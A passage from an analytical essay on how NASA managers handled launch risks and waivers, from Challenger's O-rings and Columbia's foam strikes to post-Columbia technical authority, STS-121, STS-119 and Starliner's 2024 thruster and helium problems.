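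These are probabilities of O-ring damage rather than of losing the Shuttle, and all seven flights with damage had landed safely. The last figure also extrapolates the curve 22 degrees below the coldest flight, so its exact value means little. The regression gives good reason to expect damage at 31°F, but the risk of losing the Shuttle depended on whether the secondary ring would work, which the bench tests addressed more directly.

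The Commission concluded that a careful analysis would have revealed the link between O-ring damage and low temperature, and that neither NASA nor Thiokol had carried one out. The calculations could have been done by hand, and Thiokol's engineers had the flight history. But when Boisjoly was asked the night before the launch to quantify his concern, he said he could not.

Such a table would probably not have persuaded Marshall, because Mulloy could counter that Thiokol had also fired motors on the ground at temperatures down to 40°F. None of the 11 recorded firings, eight of them at 61°F or colder, damaged a field joint. With these firings included, damage occurred in four of 12 cold motors or flights and three of 22 warm ones. A difference at least that large would arise by chance alone about 18 percent of the time.

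Whether the ground firings belonged in the table was an engineering question. Technicians had assembled those motors horizontally and smoothed the putty before firing, which may have removed the holes that let gas reach the rings in flight. That is a good reason to give the ground firings less weight, but someone would have had to make the argument late at night and persuade the others. The flight data could have shown that cold was a real warning sign, but could not have proved that the joint would fail.

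NASA did not need proof of danger to delay the launch. Thiokol's engineers could not rule out the risk, and waiting for a warmer afternoon would have taken a few hours, or another day or two if the weather stayed cold. When Mulloy asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April, he treated a question about one freezing morning as if it were a permanent rule.

### Broken rules or a lower standard

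In the Commission's view, managers had bypassed the system's safeguards. Mulloy waived constraints without telling his superiors, Marshall tried to resolve serious problems internally, and Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers to please a major customer. The Commission found the six consecutive waivers especially troubling.

Diane Vaughan set out to test whether the waivers were misconduct. Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* quotes her as defining misconduct as requiring rule violations, so she began with those the Commission had identified. She concluded that the waivers had followed NASA's rules, and that the standard for an acceptable joint had drifted as each decision built on the one before. She developed the idea of normalization of deviance from this case.

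Much of the evidence supports her. NASA's procedures allowed managers to lift a constraint with a documented rationale, and Mulloy's project left a record each time. Level I knew in 1984 that erosion was possible and approved the next flight anyway. In the hearings, one commissioner suggested to Mulloy that NASA had loosened its criteria for flying as the erosion increased, and had kept flying even when the erosion exceeded the expected maximum. Mulloy agreed, and he seemed to be describing ordinary engineering practice, which someone hiding a violation would be unlikely to do.

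The rules do not fully excuse the managers, though. NASA required launch constraints to be reported to Level II, and this one was not. A 1980 Marshall memo also required that, before a constraint was lifted, engineers establish a way to prevent the problem from recurring or have enough reason to conclude that it "will not occur" on the next flight. The project's rationale was that erosion might well recur but would be tolerable, which satisfies the memo only if "the problem" means a failed seal and not an eroded one. By 1985, most people in the project seem to have read it that way, and this change in how they interpreted the rule is an example of the drift that Vaughan described.

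The same memo made every open problem with a critical part a launch constraint until engineers met that test. The field joint was such a part, and its erosion had been an open problem since February 1984, but its record listed the launch constraints as "none".

The readings also differ on what would have happened if senior managers had known more. Thomas and Lucas both testified that they would have opposed the launch, but they said so after the accident. Better evidence comes from 19 August 1985, when Marshall and Thiokol briefed NASA Headquarters on the seals in detail. The briefing listed the erosion on earlier flights and called the lack of a good secondary seal in the field joint "most critical", but recommended continuing to fly. The Commission thought the information in the briefing was enough to require a fix before the next flight, which launched eight days later.

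On 27 January the contractor recommended against launching in the next morning's cold. The August briefing had included no such recommendation. Aldrich and Moore might well have delayed Challenger if they had heard it, so the broken reporting chain probably mattered that day. It explains much less about the previous four years, when people at every level knew of some damage and agreed to fly.

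## Foam loss reclassified as an accepted risk before Columbia

After the Challenger accident, NASA redesigned the booster joint but kept flying the Shuttle despite recurring damage from foam insulation. Pieces broke off the external fuel tank on most flights, and some hit the orbiter, the winged vehicle that carried the crew. On 16 January 2003, a large piece hit Columbia's left wing 82 seconds after liftoff. Hot gas entered the damaged wing during reentry on 1 February, and the orbiter broke up, killing all seven astronauts.

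### From a forbidden event to a repair job

The foam kept ice from forming on the cold tank. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), the Shuttle's original requirements barred the tank from shedding debris from its critical zone, except for normal erosion of the insulation by heat. The orbiter's heat-resistant tiles and wing panels therefore only had to withstand impacts of up to 0.006 foot-pounds, about the energy of a penny dropped from one foot.

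Debris struck Columbia on the first shuttle flight, in 1981, in violation of this requirement, and technicians had to replace more than 300 tiles. Engineers said they would have had difficulty clearing Columbia to fly if they had known what the tank would shed. Such damage became normal, and orbiters returned with an average of 143 gouges in their tiles, 31 of them more than an inch across.

Some of the largest pieces came from the left bipod ramp, a wedge of foam, shaped by hand, that covered one of the fittings joining the tank to the orbiter's nose. NASA first saw this ramp lose foam on STS-7 in 1983, when a 19-by-12-inch piece came off. At the next readiness review, managers closed the problem because technicians had repaired the tiles. The review documents did not mention fixing the foam.

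NASA tried to fix the foam loss after later flights. In 1990, engineers suspected that trapped gas was pushing the foam off, so they poked small vent holes in it. Tests after the Columbia accident suggested that other causes might be involved. In 1997, Columbia returned from STS-87 with 109 large gouges, and NASA spent nine flights thinning and venting the foam on another part of the tank. Managers then declared the shedding "acceptable", although the changes had only reduced it to its earlier level.

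The clearest warning came from a different source of debris. On STS-27R in 1988, insulation from a booster's nose cap gouged Atlantis in 707 places and knocked off a tile. The missing tile happened to cover a thick aluminum plate, and the commander, Robert Gibson, told the Board that without the plate, reentry heat might have burned through the orbiter's skin. NASA switched to a better material for the nose cap, but the orbiter remained vulnerable to other debris.

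### What each label required

NASA sorted such problems with several labels, and the choice of label decided who had to act.

| Label | Meaning | Who had to act |
|---|---|---|
| In-flight anomaly | A problem on a flight that needed formal resolution | A named NASA organization had to fix it before the next launch, or show that it did not threaten the vehicle or crew |
| Action | A task with a due date | The assigned office, possibly after the next launch |
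| Out-of-family | Performance outside the expected range, or never seen before | NASA's engineers had to join the contractor's in analyzing it |
| In-family | A problem seen before, analyzed and understood | The requirement for joint analysis did not apply |
| Accepted risk | A known and understood threat that nobody could fully remove and that was unlikely to recur | Managers had to agree to tolerate it |
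| Not a safety-of-flight issue | A known and understood condition that did not threaten the crew or vehicle | Technicians repaired any damage |

The shuttle program could classify a problem as "in-family" if it had happened before, even if it was outside the limits. This made it easy to justify new damage by pointing to earlier damage. Managers applied the label to foam strikes in 1993, although engineers still did not know why the foam came off.

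Offices also used "accepted risk" and "not a safety issue" almost interchangeably, although an accepted risk is a safety issue. After STS-50 in 1992, when foam from the bipod ramp caused the largest single area of tile damage seen until then, one office closed the problem as an accepted risk and another as not a safety issue.

Foam loss did not meet NASA's definition of an accepted risk. Images showed shedding on 65 of the 79 missions that had usable pictures, so it could not be considered unlikely to recur. NASA also did not fully understand its cause, according to a list of the Board's findings published by Spaceflight Now.

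### The decision after STS-112

On 7 October 2002, 33 seconds into STS-112, a 4-by-5-by-12-inch piece of the left bipod ramp broke off and hit a ring attaching one of the boosters to the tank. It left a gouge about 4 inches wide and 3 inches deep. The group that studied launch images recommended classifying the loss as an in-flight anomaly, as NASA had done with every earlier bipod loss it had noticed.

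The program's control board, chaired by program manager Ron Dittemore, instead told the tank project to find the cause and propose a fix by 5 December. NASA planned to launch STS-113 on 10 November. The deadline later slipped until after the planned return of the next flight, STS-107, which was Columbia's last mission, so NASA planned to launch both missions before the explanation was due.

If the STS-112 foam loss had been labeled an anomaly, someone would have had to justify flying before STS-113, and the STS-107 review would have had to discuss the foam loss if the anomaly was still open. The label would not have guaranteed a fix, because managers had closed earlier anomalies by repairing tiles and, since 1992, had sometimes launched with a foam anomaly still open. The documents for the STS-107 review contain no discussion of the STS-112 foam loss, and the program's rules did not require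 any because the problem was classified only as an action.

### Testing the STS-113 flight rationale

Managers discussed the foam at the STS-113 readiness review on 31 October. CBS News reported that it was the tank specialists' only "special topic". Jerry Smelser, who managed the tank project, presented a flight rationale based mostly on nothing having changed.

| Claim | Was it accurate? | What it implied for the next flight |
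|---|---|---|
| The ramp's design, materials and process had not changed for dozens of flights | No, the design had changed with tank 76 | If true, the next tank would have the same weakness as the one that had just shed foam |
| Foam had caused no safety-of-flight damage in 112 flights | It had not caused a disaster | Little about a rare disaster |
| Workers with more than 20 years' experience had applied the foam, using approved methods | Possibly | Little, because the claim also covered the tank that shed foam on STS-112 |
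| Inspection and handling had not changed | Possibly | Little, because inspectors had no approved way to find flaws inside the finished foam |
| The chance of losing foam was no higher or lower than before | Possibly | Foam was as likely as ever to come off |
| The tank was safe to fly, with no added risk | Not established | "No added risk" compared the flight with earlier ones whose risk nobody had worked out |

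NASA's headquarters safety office estimated a 99 percent chance that the same area would not shed foam. The office used a span of 61 flights that excluded the three earlier known losses, and it assumed that the left and right ramps were equally likely to fail. One loss from 122 ramps gives a rate of about 0.8 percent, which would explain the estimate. But no one had seen the right ramp lose foam, and NASA's existing images showed six losses from the left ramp in 71 flights, or about 8 percent. Nobody had noticed two of those six until the Board asked for a search.

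Bryan O'Connor, NASA's head of safety, objected to the claim that foam was not a safety-of-flight issue. The participants agreed to call it an accepted risk instead and signed the certificate of flight readiness. O'Connor's wording was more honest, but it led to no changes to the tank. Engineers also did not update the hazard report, because NASA had no process requiring them to do so after an anomaly.

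### What 112 safe flights could show

The record of safe flights was the most persuasive part of the rationale. The table shows how much that record proved, assuming that foam comes off the left ramp on one flight in ten, close to the Board's count of seven losses in 72 flights with good images, and that each loss has the same chance of destroying the orbiter. It compares several possible values of that chance with the 112 flights and the four bipod losses that NASA knew of by October 2002.

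| Chance that one foam loss destroys the orbiter | Risk per flight | Chance of 112 flights without a disaster | Chance of surviving four foam losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 89% | 96% |
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 | 32% | 66% |
| 1 in 5 | 1 in 50 | 10% | 41% |
| 1 in 2 | 1 in 20 | 0.3% | 6% |

The safe flights were good evidence against the risk in the last row, but they could not distinguish well between the risks in the first two, which differ by a factor of ten. A record of *n* successes and no failures is still compatible with a failure rate of up to about 3/*n*, because at that rate the chance of a clean record is about 5 percent. For 112 flights, the limit is about 1 in 37. NASA would have needed about 3,000 flights without a disaster to show in the same way that the risk was below 1 in 1,000.

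The four known losses were even weaker evidence of safety. An engineer who at first thought that a 1-in-100 and a 1-in-10 chance of disaster per foam loss were equally likely should have raised the probability of the lower figure only from 50 to 59 percent after four safe landings. The flights also tested only the strikes that happened to occur, and a larger piece, or one that hit a weaker spot, could do far more damage.

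Managers had some evidence besides the landings. A 1990 study by Elisabeth Paté-Cornell and Paul Fishback estimated that tile failures would destroy the orbiter on about one flight in 1,000, and attributed about 40 percent of that risk to debris. This supported the view that most strikes were harmless, but the study did not cover the carbon panels on the front of the wings. It also found that damage to a small share of the tiles accounted for most of the risk, so the danger of a strike depended on where it hit.

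Ground tests could have provided better evidence, because engineers could choose the foam's size, speed and target instead of waiting for a dangerous strike. NASA had fired foam at tiles, but only in pieces up to 3 cubic inches. The piece that came off on STS-112 was 240 cubic inches.

### The February 2004 date

NASA was also trying to launch Node 2, a section of the International Space Station, on 19 February 2004. The station was over budget and behind schedule, and NASA feared losing White House and congressional support. Headquarters sent managers a screensaver that counted down to the launch date. By late summer 2002, NASA needed to fly ten flights in less than 16 months to meet that date.

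A long delay to STS-113 would have threatened this date and kept the station's crew in orbit past a 180-day limit. The limit was a legitimate reason to launch on time, since long stays in space affect astronauts' health. But the limit also made it inconvenient to classify the foam loss as an anomaly, because the tank project would then have had about five weeks to resolve a problem that had recurred for almost 20 years.

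Senior managers told the Board that there had been no undue pressure, but employees said there had been, and some worried that it might compromise safety. The Board sided with the employees, and the briefing charts support them. More than half the slides in the managers' monthly reports to NASA's administrator were typically about the days of margin left before Node 2. By December 2002 there was no margin left, and managers expected to miss the Node 2 date by one to two months even with extra shifts and holiday work.

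The Board found only that the schedule "may have begun to influence" managers, which does not show that it caused the decision on the foam. Years of safe landings had already made foam loss look routine, and either that record or the schedule could have led to the same decision. The two probably reinforced each other, since managers who thought foam was harmless had little reason to delay a launch over it.

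### Proving danger during Columbia's last flight

The day after Columbia's launch, engineers studying launch film saw that debris had hit the left wing, though no camera had a clear view of the impact. Contractor engineers estimated that the foam was traveling at about 750 feet per second. Their analysis used a volume of 1,200 cubic inches, five times that of the piece from STS-112. Foam of that size and speed would have had about 13,000 foot-pounds of energy, some two million times the original impact requirement.

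Engineers and managers asked three times for pictures of the wing in orbit. Rodney Rocha, a NASA engineer who helped lead the team assessing the damage, wrote on 21 January that without better images its answers might range from acceptable to "horrible", with no way to narrow the range.

Linda Ham, who chaired the mission management team, asked several managers, but not the damage assessment team, whether anyone had a "requirement" for the images. The managers said no, and NASA canceled its request to the military within 90 minutes of making it. Ham later said she had not known that the damage assessment team wanted the images. The engineers had sent their request through their own department instead of the usual mission channels, which made it look like a technical wish instead of an urgent need.

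The engineers were in a position similar to Thiokol's the night before Challenger's last launch. They needed pictures to find out whether the wing was damaged, but they first had to show that the pictures were necessary. If managers had started from the rule that a vehicle must be shown to be safe, the lack of a clear view would have been a reason to get the pictures.

Engineers also resolved uncertainty in the calculations in favor of concluding that the shuttle was safe. A computer model called Crater predicted that the foam had dug deeper than the tiles were thick. Engineers discounted this because the model had overestimated damage in tests with small pieces. But this piece was 400 times larger than any in those tests, so they could not know whether the model would still overestimate the damage. For the wing's carbon panels, they used a formula based on ice impacts, which predicted a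 hole at impact angles above 15 degrees. On one possible path, the foam hit at 21 degrees. The engineers judged that the panel would hold because foam is less dense than ice, and nobody analyzed it further.

On 21 January, Ham reread the STS-113 rationale and wrote to Dittemore that it "was lousy then and still is". She had attended the review that accepted it. Her main concern was whether it would support the next mission, whose launch she was also responsible for preparing. The next day she asked whether NASA could say that foam loss would never endanger the orbiter because foam had such low density. Lambert Austin, who headed Shuttle systems integration, replied "NO" and explained that the program had repeatedly concluded it could not rule out a catastrophe.

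Ham also argued that pictures were pointless because nobody could repair the damage. The Board later described a possible rescue and a possible repair, either of which might have saved the crew. On STS-27R in 1988, flight controllers had asked the crew to inspect that orbiter's damage with a camera on its robotic arm. Columbia carried no arm on its last flight, so the crew would have needed a spacewalk to see the front of the wing near the fuselage.

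### Experiments on near misses

Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley, management researchers at Georgetown University, tested whether people treat near misses as successes. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), they asked students, NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager whose mission ended in success, a near miss or failure. Participants rated the manager about as highly after a near miss as after a success, and lower after a failure. Because only chance separates a near miss from a failure, participants were partly rewarding luck.

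In a second experiment, Dillon and Tinsley gave all participants the same data on the chance of failure, but only one group also read about earlier near misses. That group judged the risk to be lower and chose the riskier option more often. A near miss can be real evidence when the risk is unknown, as the calculation for the foam strikes showed, but it should count for little when people already have good figures.

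Such experiments can show that near-miss information changes individual judgments, because the groups differ in only one respect, but not how much it affects a readiness review, whose members know the hardware and can challenge one another. Real boards also face pressures that the experiments leave out. Calling foam dangerous during STS-107 would have meant contradicting a conclusion that many of the managers had helped to reach at a formal review less than three months earlier.

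Later studies by the same researchers suggest that the effect extends beyond spaceflight but depends on how people see the near miss. Occupational Health & Safety's *Study Finds Disaster Near-Misses Can Produce Sense of Security* (2011) reports that both risk professionals and members of the public took fewer precautions after near misses involving floods or hurricanes. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, found that people became more careful if a near miss looked like a disaster that had almost happened. The STS-113 slides instead presented the earlier flights as disasters that had not happened.

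Evidence from real hurricanes is mixed. In *Close encounters*, Dillon cites a study by Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter, who found no "cry wolf" effect in 1996, when Hurricane Fran approached soon after Hurricane Bertha had missed South Carolina. Their study only partly tests the theory, because a storm that goes elsewhere is closer to a false alarm than to a lucky escape.

Records from NASA's uncrewed missions offer a closer comparison to the decisions about foam. BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* describes a study of in-flight anomalies from 1989 to 2010, which found that NASA recognized near misses better when its leaders emphasized safety and the project's importance. The researchers could not control when leaders emphasized these things, and a recent accident might have made both leaders and engineers more alert.

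## Who may grant a waiver: changes after Columbia

Before the Columbia accident, the Shuttle program largely controlled its own technical requirements and the waivers to them. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *CAIB recommendations* (2003) called for an independent Technical Engineering Authority responsible for the requirements and all waivers to them. The aviation journalist Warwick quoted board member Stephen Turcotte as saying "the programme should not be deciding its own margins".

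NASA first set up an Independent Technical Authority in the chief engineer's office. The Return to Flight Task Group, which checked NASA's response to the board, accepted this as meeting the recommendation's intent, according to a report published by SpaceRef. After Shuttle flights resumed in 2005, the chief engineer and the administrator moved the authority into NASA's existing engineering organizations. Engineers there knew the hardware better than a separate office could, but they worked closely with the programs they were supposed to check.

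NASA also created the Engineering and Safety Center, which tests and analyzes problems independently of the programs and draws on specialists from across the country. It can't grant or refuse a waiver, but it can provide a second analysis for the people who make that decision to compare with the program's own.

### The steps of a waiver

Today's technical authorities for engineering, safety and health get their funding from outside the programs they oversee. NPR 7120.5, the agency's project-management directive, divides the decision among several people when a waiver would put a crew at risk. For a crewed spacecraft with a valve that closes too slowly, the steps would be roughly these:

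| Step | Who takes it | What they decide |
|---|---|---|
| Draft | The engineers or contractor responsible for the valve | How to describe the shortfall and the hazard, and why flying is safe enough |
| Technical concurrence | The technical authority responsible for the requirement | Whether the engineering case holds up |
| Safety concurrence | The safety organization | Whether the risk is acceptable |
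| Consent | The astronauts or their official spokesperson, and their supervisors | Whether they will take the risk |
| Acceptance | The program manager | Whether the program will accept the risk |

NASA's arrangement is weaker than the Columbia board's proposal, which would have given an independent authority complete control over waivers. The program manager still accepts the risk, and more senior officials can overrule the technical authority's veto.

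To get the crew's consent, someone has to tell the astronauts about the problem, which nobody did for Challenger's crew. But the astronauts mostly depend on the same flight rationale as everyone else, so their consent adds little protection if that rationale is wrong.

If an official formally dissents, the two sides jointly write up the facts they agree on and each side's arguments and recommendation. The dispute then goes up through both the program's managers and the technical authorities. In the meantime, the manager can proceed at risk after informing the next level of both chains.

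### STS-121: a launch over two objections

NASA's chief engineer and its safety chief both opposed flying Discovery on STS-121 in 2006. On the previous flight, a large foam ramp on the external tank had shed a piece weighing about a pound. NASA removed that ramp but kept the smaller ice frost ramps, which insulated brackets along the tank.

Wayne Hale, by then the Shuttle program manager, acknowledged that the remaining ramps were a risk. But removing the large ramp was already the biggest aerodynamic change since the Shuttle first flew, and he wanted to make one change at a time, according to *NASA's Next Shuttle to Fly Without Ice Frost Ramp Fix*. His caution was reasonable, because a hurried redesign could have created a new source of debris.

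Many engineers wanted to rate the hazard "probable/catastrophic". Harwood (2006), in *Debate still rages about shuttle fuel tank foam risks*, explained that this meant foam from the ramps would probably cause a catastrophe at some point in the program's remaining 17 flights. If "probable" meant a 50 percent chance over those flights, the risk on each flight would be

1 − 0.5^(1/17) ≈ 0.04,

or about 1 in 25. An engineer could therefore believe that the ramps were unacceptable for the rest of the program and still think that the next flight would very likely succeed.

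At the flight readiness review on 16 and 17 June, chief engineer Chris Scolese and safety chief Bryan O'Connor voted "no go". A propulsion engineering group drawn from three NASA centers also called the risk unacceptable, according to NASASpaceflight's *Dissent against STS-121 launch was widespread* (2006).

Scolese and O'Connor signed the certificate of flight readiness but crossed out the statement that they concurred with the launch. In handwritten remarks published by Spaceflight Now, Scolese wrote that he remained "no go based upon potential loss of vehicle", but that he would not appeal for this mission because the crew could take shelter on the space station. O'Connor also gave the risk to the vehicle as his reason. Some news reports said the two men opposed the launch and others said they did not. Both were partly right, since the men disagreed with the decision but chose not to fight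 it.

O'Connor and Scolese (2006) said in a joint statement that NASA should redesign the ramps before the flight but that the crew could return safely. If foam damaged Discovery, the astronauts could wait on the station while NASA launched a second Shuttle to rescue them. If this plan saved the crew nine times out of ten, a 1-in-25 risk of losing the vehicle would mean a 1-in-250 risk of losing the crew. The plan depended on the crew finding the damage and Discovery reaching the station, and it offered no protection if debris destroyed the Shuttle during launch.

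NASA administrator Michael Griffin decided to fly. *Safety chief, top engineer discuss shuttle decision* (Harwood, 2006) reports that he did not agree that the ramps posed a "probable/catastrophic" threat. He treated the danger as a risk to the vehicle and the program more than to the crew. He also worried that a long delay would crowd the remaining station flights before the Shuttle's planned retirement in 2010, creating dangerous schedule pressure. That argument deserves some weight, because the schedule for Node 2 had put similar pressure on managers before the Columbia accident, but it can justify almost any launch during a program with a fixed end date.

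Discovery launched on 4 July and returned safely, as it probably would have done even at a risk of 1 in 25.

Independence changed who made the decision to launch and what that person knew, but it did not change the decision itself or lead NASA to gather much more evidence about the ramps. O'Connor told reporters that he had voted "no go" partly to make sure the question reached Griffin, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NASA Officials Explain Dissent Over Shuttle Launch*. By contrast, the objections Thiokol raised the night before Challenger's last launch never reached the senior officials responsible for the flight.

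NASA also recorded the risk more honestly than it had before Columbia. In 2002, O'Connor's objection to the foam rationale led managers to relabel the problem as an accepted risk. In 2006, Discovery became the first Shuttle to fly with a system formally classified as an "unacceptable risk", according to Spaceflight Now. The label kept the problem visible, but flying anyway could also have led managers to treat the classification as negotiable.

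### STS-119: repeated reviews of a valve

In November 2008, a piece broke off a valve in Endeavour's main propulsion system during launch. The valve was one of three that controlled the flow of hydrogen gas from the engines back to the external tank to keep the tank pressurized. The piece came from the poppet, a tapered plug that moved up and down to regulate the flow. Endeavour completed its mission, but engineers worried that a fragment from another valve could puncture a hydrogen line.

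The next Shuttle to fly was Discovery, on STS-119, and NASA could not simply buy new valves for it. NASA's *Getting to Yes* (2013) explains that only twelve flight-certified valves existed, three of them spares. Nobody had made them for years, and NASA had shut down its acceptance-testing facility. Similar valves had failed twice in ground tests in the early 1990s, but this was the first failure in flight.

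At the readiness review on 3 February 2009, the engineering and safety organizations said that significant work remained. NASA delayed the launch so that engineers could develop the flight rationale and fire particles at samples of the pipe to see what a fragment would do. A second review on 20 February lasted 13 hours. Managers could not reach a consensus and gave up the planned date of 27 February without setting a new one (Harwood, 2009, *Shuttle launch put on hold*).

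NASA then replaced Discovery's valves with others that technicians had examined using eddy currents. This method induces small electric currents in the metal and detects cracks by the disturbances they cause. The inspection was useful only if it could reliably find cracks of the relevant size, so the NASA Engineering and Safety Center's *STS-126 MPS#2 GH2 Flow Control Valve Broken Poppet* included a study of how likely the inspection was to detect them.

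If each of a Shuttle's three valves has a 10 percent chance of being cracked, the chance that at least one is cracked is 27 percent. If all three pass an inspection that finds 90 percent of cracks and never rejects a good valve, that chance falls to about 3 percent. If the inspection finds only half of the cracks, the chance falls to 15 percent. Managers would therefore learn little from the valves passing unless they also knew how often the inspection missed a crack.

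Managers approved the flight at a third review on 6 March, and Discovery launched on 15 March after a delay of about a month. The engineers' objections had led to changes in both the hardware and the evidence, which gave managers a much better reason to approve the launch.

The way the leaders ran the reviews probably helped. NASA's *From the Director* (2013) describes the leaders pausing after each critical phase and asking everyone at the central table for specific comments. By contrast, at the control boards that the National Research Council observed in the 1980s, a waiver could pass simply because nobody was assigned a task.

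NASA later used STS-119 as a case study in collaborative problem-solving, and an agency naturally picks a success for that purpose. STS-119 was also an easier case than STS-121. Engineers could inspect and swap valves in weeks, while redesigning and testing the foam ramps would have taken much longer, and managers had no long record of safe flights with broken valves to reassure them. By STS-119, Scolese, who had voted "no go" in 2006, was acting administrator, so any appeal would have ended with him.

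### The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel

The technical authorities work for NASA, so they depend on the agency's leaders. The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel gives Congress a separate view, but it cannot stop a launch or refuse a waiver. Congress created the panel in 1968, after a fire killed the three Apollo 1 astronauts during a ground test. Its members attend NASA meetings, talk to employees and contractors, hold quarterly public meetings, and report each year to Congress and the administrator.

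The panel is most useful for questioning a plan before a program has built the hardware and needs exceptions to fly it. In its annual report of February 2026, the panel called the plan for Artemis III, then a Moon landing, high risk because it involved too many firsts. Two days later NASA announced major changes to the Artemis program, including making Artemis III a test in Earth orbit. The report can't have caused such a large change in two days, but the panel had raised many of the same concerns in earlier years.

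The panel now has similar worries about Artemis IV, which would make the landing instead. SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Safety Panel Concerned About Artemis IV, Future Access to LEO* (2026) reported in October that members were preparing a recommendation to re-examine the mission. NASA required only one uncrewed test of the lander, which includes a landing and an engine restart but not a return to lunar orbit. If NASA keeps that test plan, a later readiness review will have to judge the ascent without a full demonstration. Nobody would need a waiver, because NASA doesn't require a full demonstration.

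The panel relies heavily on what NASA and its contractors tell it, and their accounts sometimes conflict. Panel member Charlie Precourt said members had been told the lander would need 22 launches to supply its propellant. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX is building the lander, said it would need six to eight.

A critic at NASA Watch complained that the panel's latest annual report mostly repeated what it had said for decades. Such repetition can mean that the panel has run out of ideas or that NASA has not acted on its advice. The report's recommendation that NASA develop a 20-year strategic vision based on how it will manage risk dates from 2021.

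### Fewer staff and a chief engineer with two jobs

About 22 percent of NASA's civil servants left through deferred-resignation programs in a year. Allwork.Space's *NASA workforce cuts put major space projects at risk* (2026) reported that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the cuts had affected 25 of 36 major projects. That figure doesn't show how many of the effects involved safety. A technical authority's agreement to a waiver means little if it doesn't have enough experienced engineers to check the program's analysis.

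The safety panel listed staff losses and technical authority among NASA's most serious challenges. During the 2025 departures, SpacePolicyOnline's *One Fifth of NASA's Workforce Take Voluntary Departure Options* (2025) quoted NASA as saying that safety remained a top priority. Administrator Jared Isaacman has since welcomed the panel's criticism and promised to convert some contractor jobs to civil service posts to rebuild NASA's expertise. In June 2026, panel members said NASA had clarified responsibilities during commercial crew missions, and in October they praised many of Isaacman's changes.

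In May 2026, NASA made its associate administrator, Amit Kshatriya, its chief engineer as well, saying this would ensure "continuity and autonomy in critical engineering decisions" (NASA, 2026). Scott Pace, a former NASA official who directs George Washington University's Space Policy Institute, told SpacePolicyOnline that the wider reorganization looked reasonable.

The arrangement partly protects against the conflict that the Columbia board described. The mission directorates, which run the programs, now report to the administrator instead of to Kshatriya, so he does not directly manage the programs whose waivers his engineers review. But he is also NASA's most senior civil servant, and the center directors, who employ many of the engineers, report to him. In 2006, Scolese could vote "no go" without also answering for the agency's wider performance. Kshatriya's job gives him more reason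 than Scolese had to want a launch to go ahead.

His two roles may leave more of the engineering work to his deputy. In October, NASA (2026) named Christina Koch, who flew around the Moon on Artemis II that April, acting deputy chief engineer from 1 November. She knows what it is like to give consent at the end of the waiver process.

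## Starliner's crewed flight test and its return without the crew

In the summer of 2024, NASA had to decide whether Starliner, a spacecraft owned by Boeing, could safely bring two astronauts home. It had lost several thrusters on its way to the International Space Station during its first crewed flight. After nearly three months of tests and arguments, NASA landed the capsule without them. That decision was cautious, but NASA had launched the crew despite several known problems in the spacecraft's propulsion system.

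NASA hired two companies in 2014 so that it could still reach the station if one spacecraft could not fly. The fixed-price contracts were worth $4.2 billion for Boeing and $2.6 billion for SpaceX, according to *NASA’s Commercial Crew Program Faces Schedule Delays, Cost Increases, and Safety Challenges*, a summary of an audit by the agency's inspector general. NASA certified SpaceX's Dragon in 2020. Boeing's Starliner failed to reach the station on an uncrewed test in 2019 and succeeded on a second one in 2022.

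### Four problems before launch

Thrusters failed on both uncrewed tests. Engineers misdiagnosed several of these failures as sensor faults, according to New Space Economy, an unsigned digest of NASA's later investigation report. The computer could fire a thruster for as little as 5 milliseconds, but the spacecraft recorded the pressure inside it at much longer intervals. If it took ten readings a second, it would catch a 5-millisecond pulse only about one time in 20. NASA had also blamed sensors after STS-51-F, but in that case other measurements showed that the engine was healthy, and Starliner's engineers had much less evidence of that kind.

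Before the crewed flight, NASA announced that all anomalies from the 2022 test were closed. Jared Isaacman, who later became NASA's administrator, said that investigations of the uncrewed flights had often ended without finding even the direct cause, and that engineers had applied a fix or accepted the failure as unexplained. A reviewer who saw only that an anomaly was closed could not tell whether engineers understood its cause.

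Tests before the 2019 flight had shown that Starliner's thrusters might get hotter than their qualified limits. Later ground tests did not settle the question, because technicians cooled the thrusters between runs and did not reproduce the heat from the larger engines next to them. NASA still accepted the risk for the crewed flight. The Space Review's *We failed them* quotes the investigators' conclusion that NASA did so "without resolving the core thermal qualification issues" and mischaracterized the severity of the risk.

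Shortly before launch, engineers also found a flaw in the backups for the deorbit burn, the engine firing that slows the spacecraft for its return to Earth. NASA required Starliner to be able to complete this burn after any two failures, but the design had fallen short of this since early development. Aviation Week's *NASA, Boeing Find, Address Starliner ‘Design Vulnerability’* reported that a new procedure had restored the redundancy. But New Space Economy reports that the program accepted a variance, in effect a waiver, and flew with protection against only one failure. Both accounts could be true if the new procedure covered only some combinations of failures.

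If Starliner had three independent ways to make the burn, each with a 1 percent chance of failure, losing one would raise the chance of total failure from one in a million to one in 10,000. As with the Shuttle's fuel sensors, the real risk could have been higher, because Starliner's options shared a propulsion system with a known heat problem and a known leak.

The leak was in the helium system, which pushes propellant from the tanks to the thrusters. NASA and Boeing launched without stopping it, relying on enough helium remaining for the mission. Investigators later found that seven of the eight helium manifolds, the branches that distribute the gas, had leaked during the flight. They attributed the leaks mainly to a seal material that the oxidizer degraded, and also to badly sized O-rings.

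If each manifold had an independent 1-in-8 chance of leaking, the chance of at least seven leaking would be about 1 in 300,000. So the leak found before launch was probably an early sign of a weakness the seals shared. A sound flight rationale would have needed to include a reason why the other seals were unlikely to leak.

The table sorts the four problems by the ways a program can fly outside a limit. The published accounts do not include every approval document, so the third column relies partly on judgment.

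| Problem | What managers did | How they got past the limit | What happened in flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thruster failures on the uncrewed tests | Closed the anomalies, some as sensor faults | Judged that the thrusters had worked | Five thrusters shut down |
| Heat above the qualified range | Accepted the risk and described it as milder than it was | Mostly reclassification | Heat contributed to the shutdowns |
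| Too few backups for the deorbit burn | Added a procedure and apparently granted a variance | A waiver, at least in part | The burn succeeded |
| Helium leak | Launched with the leak | Judged that enough helium would remain | Seven of eight manifolds leaked, but the helium lasted |

Only the deorbit problem seems to have led to anything like a formal waiver, so judging the flight's risk by its waivers would have missed the thruster problem, which endangered the crew the next day.

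### Why the docking was a justified departure

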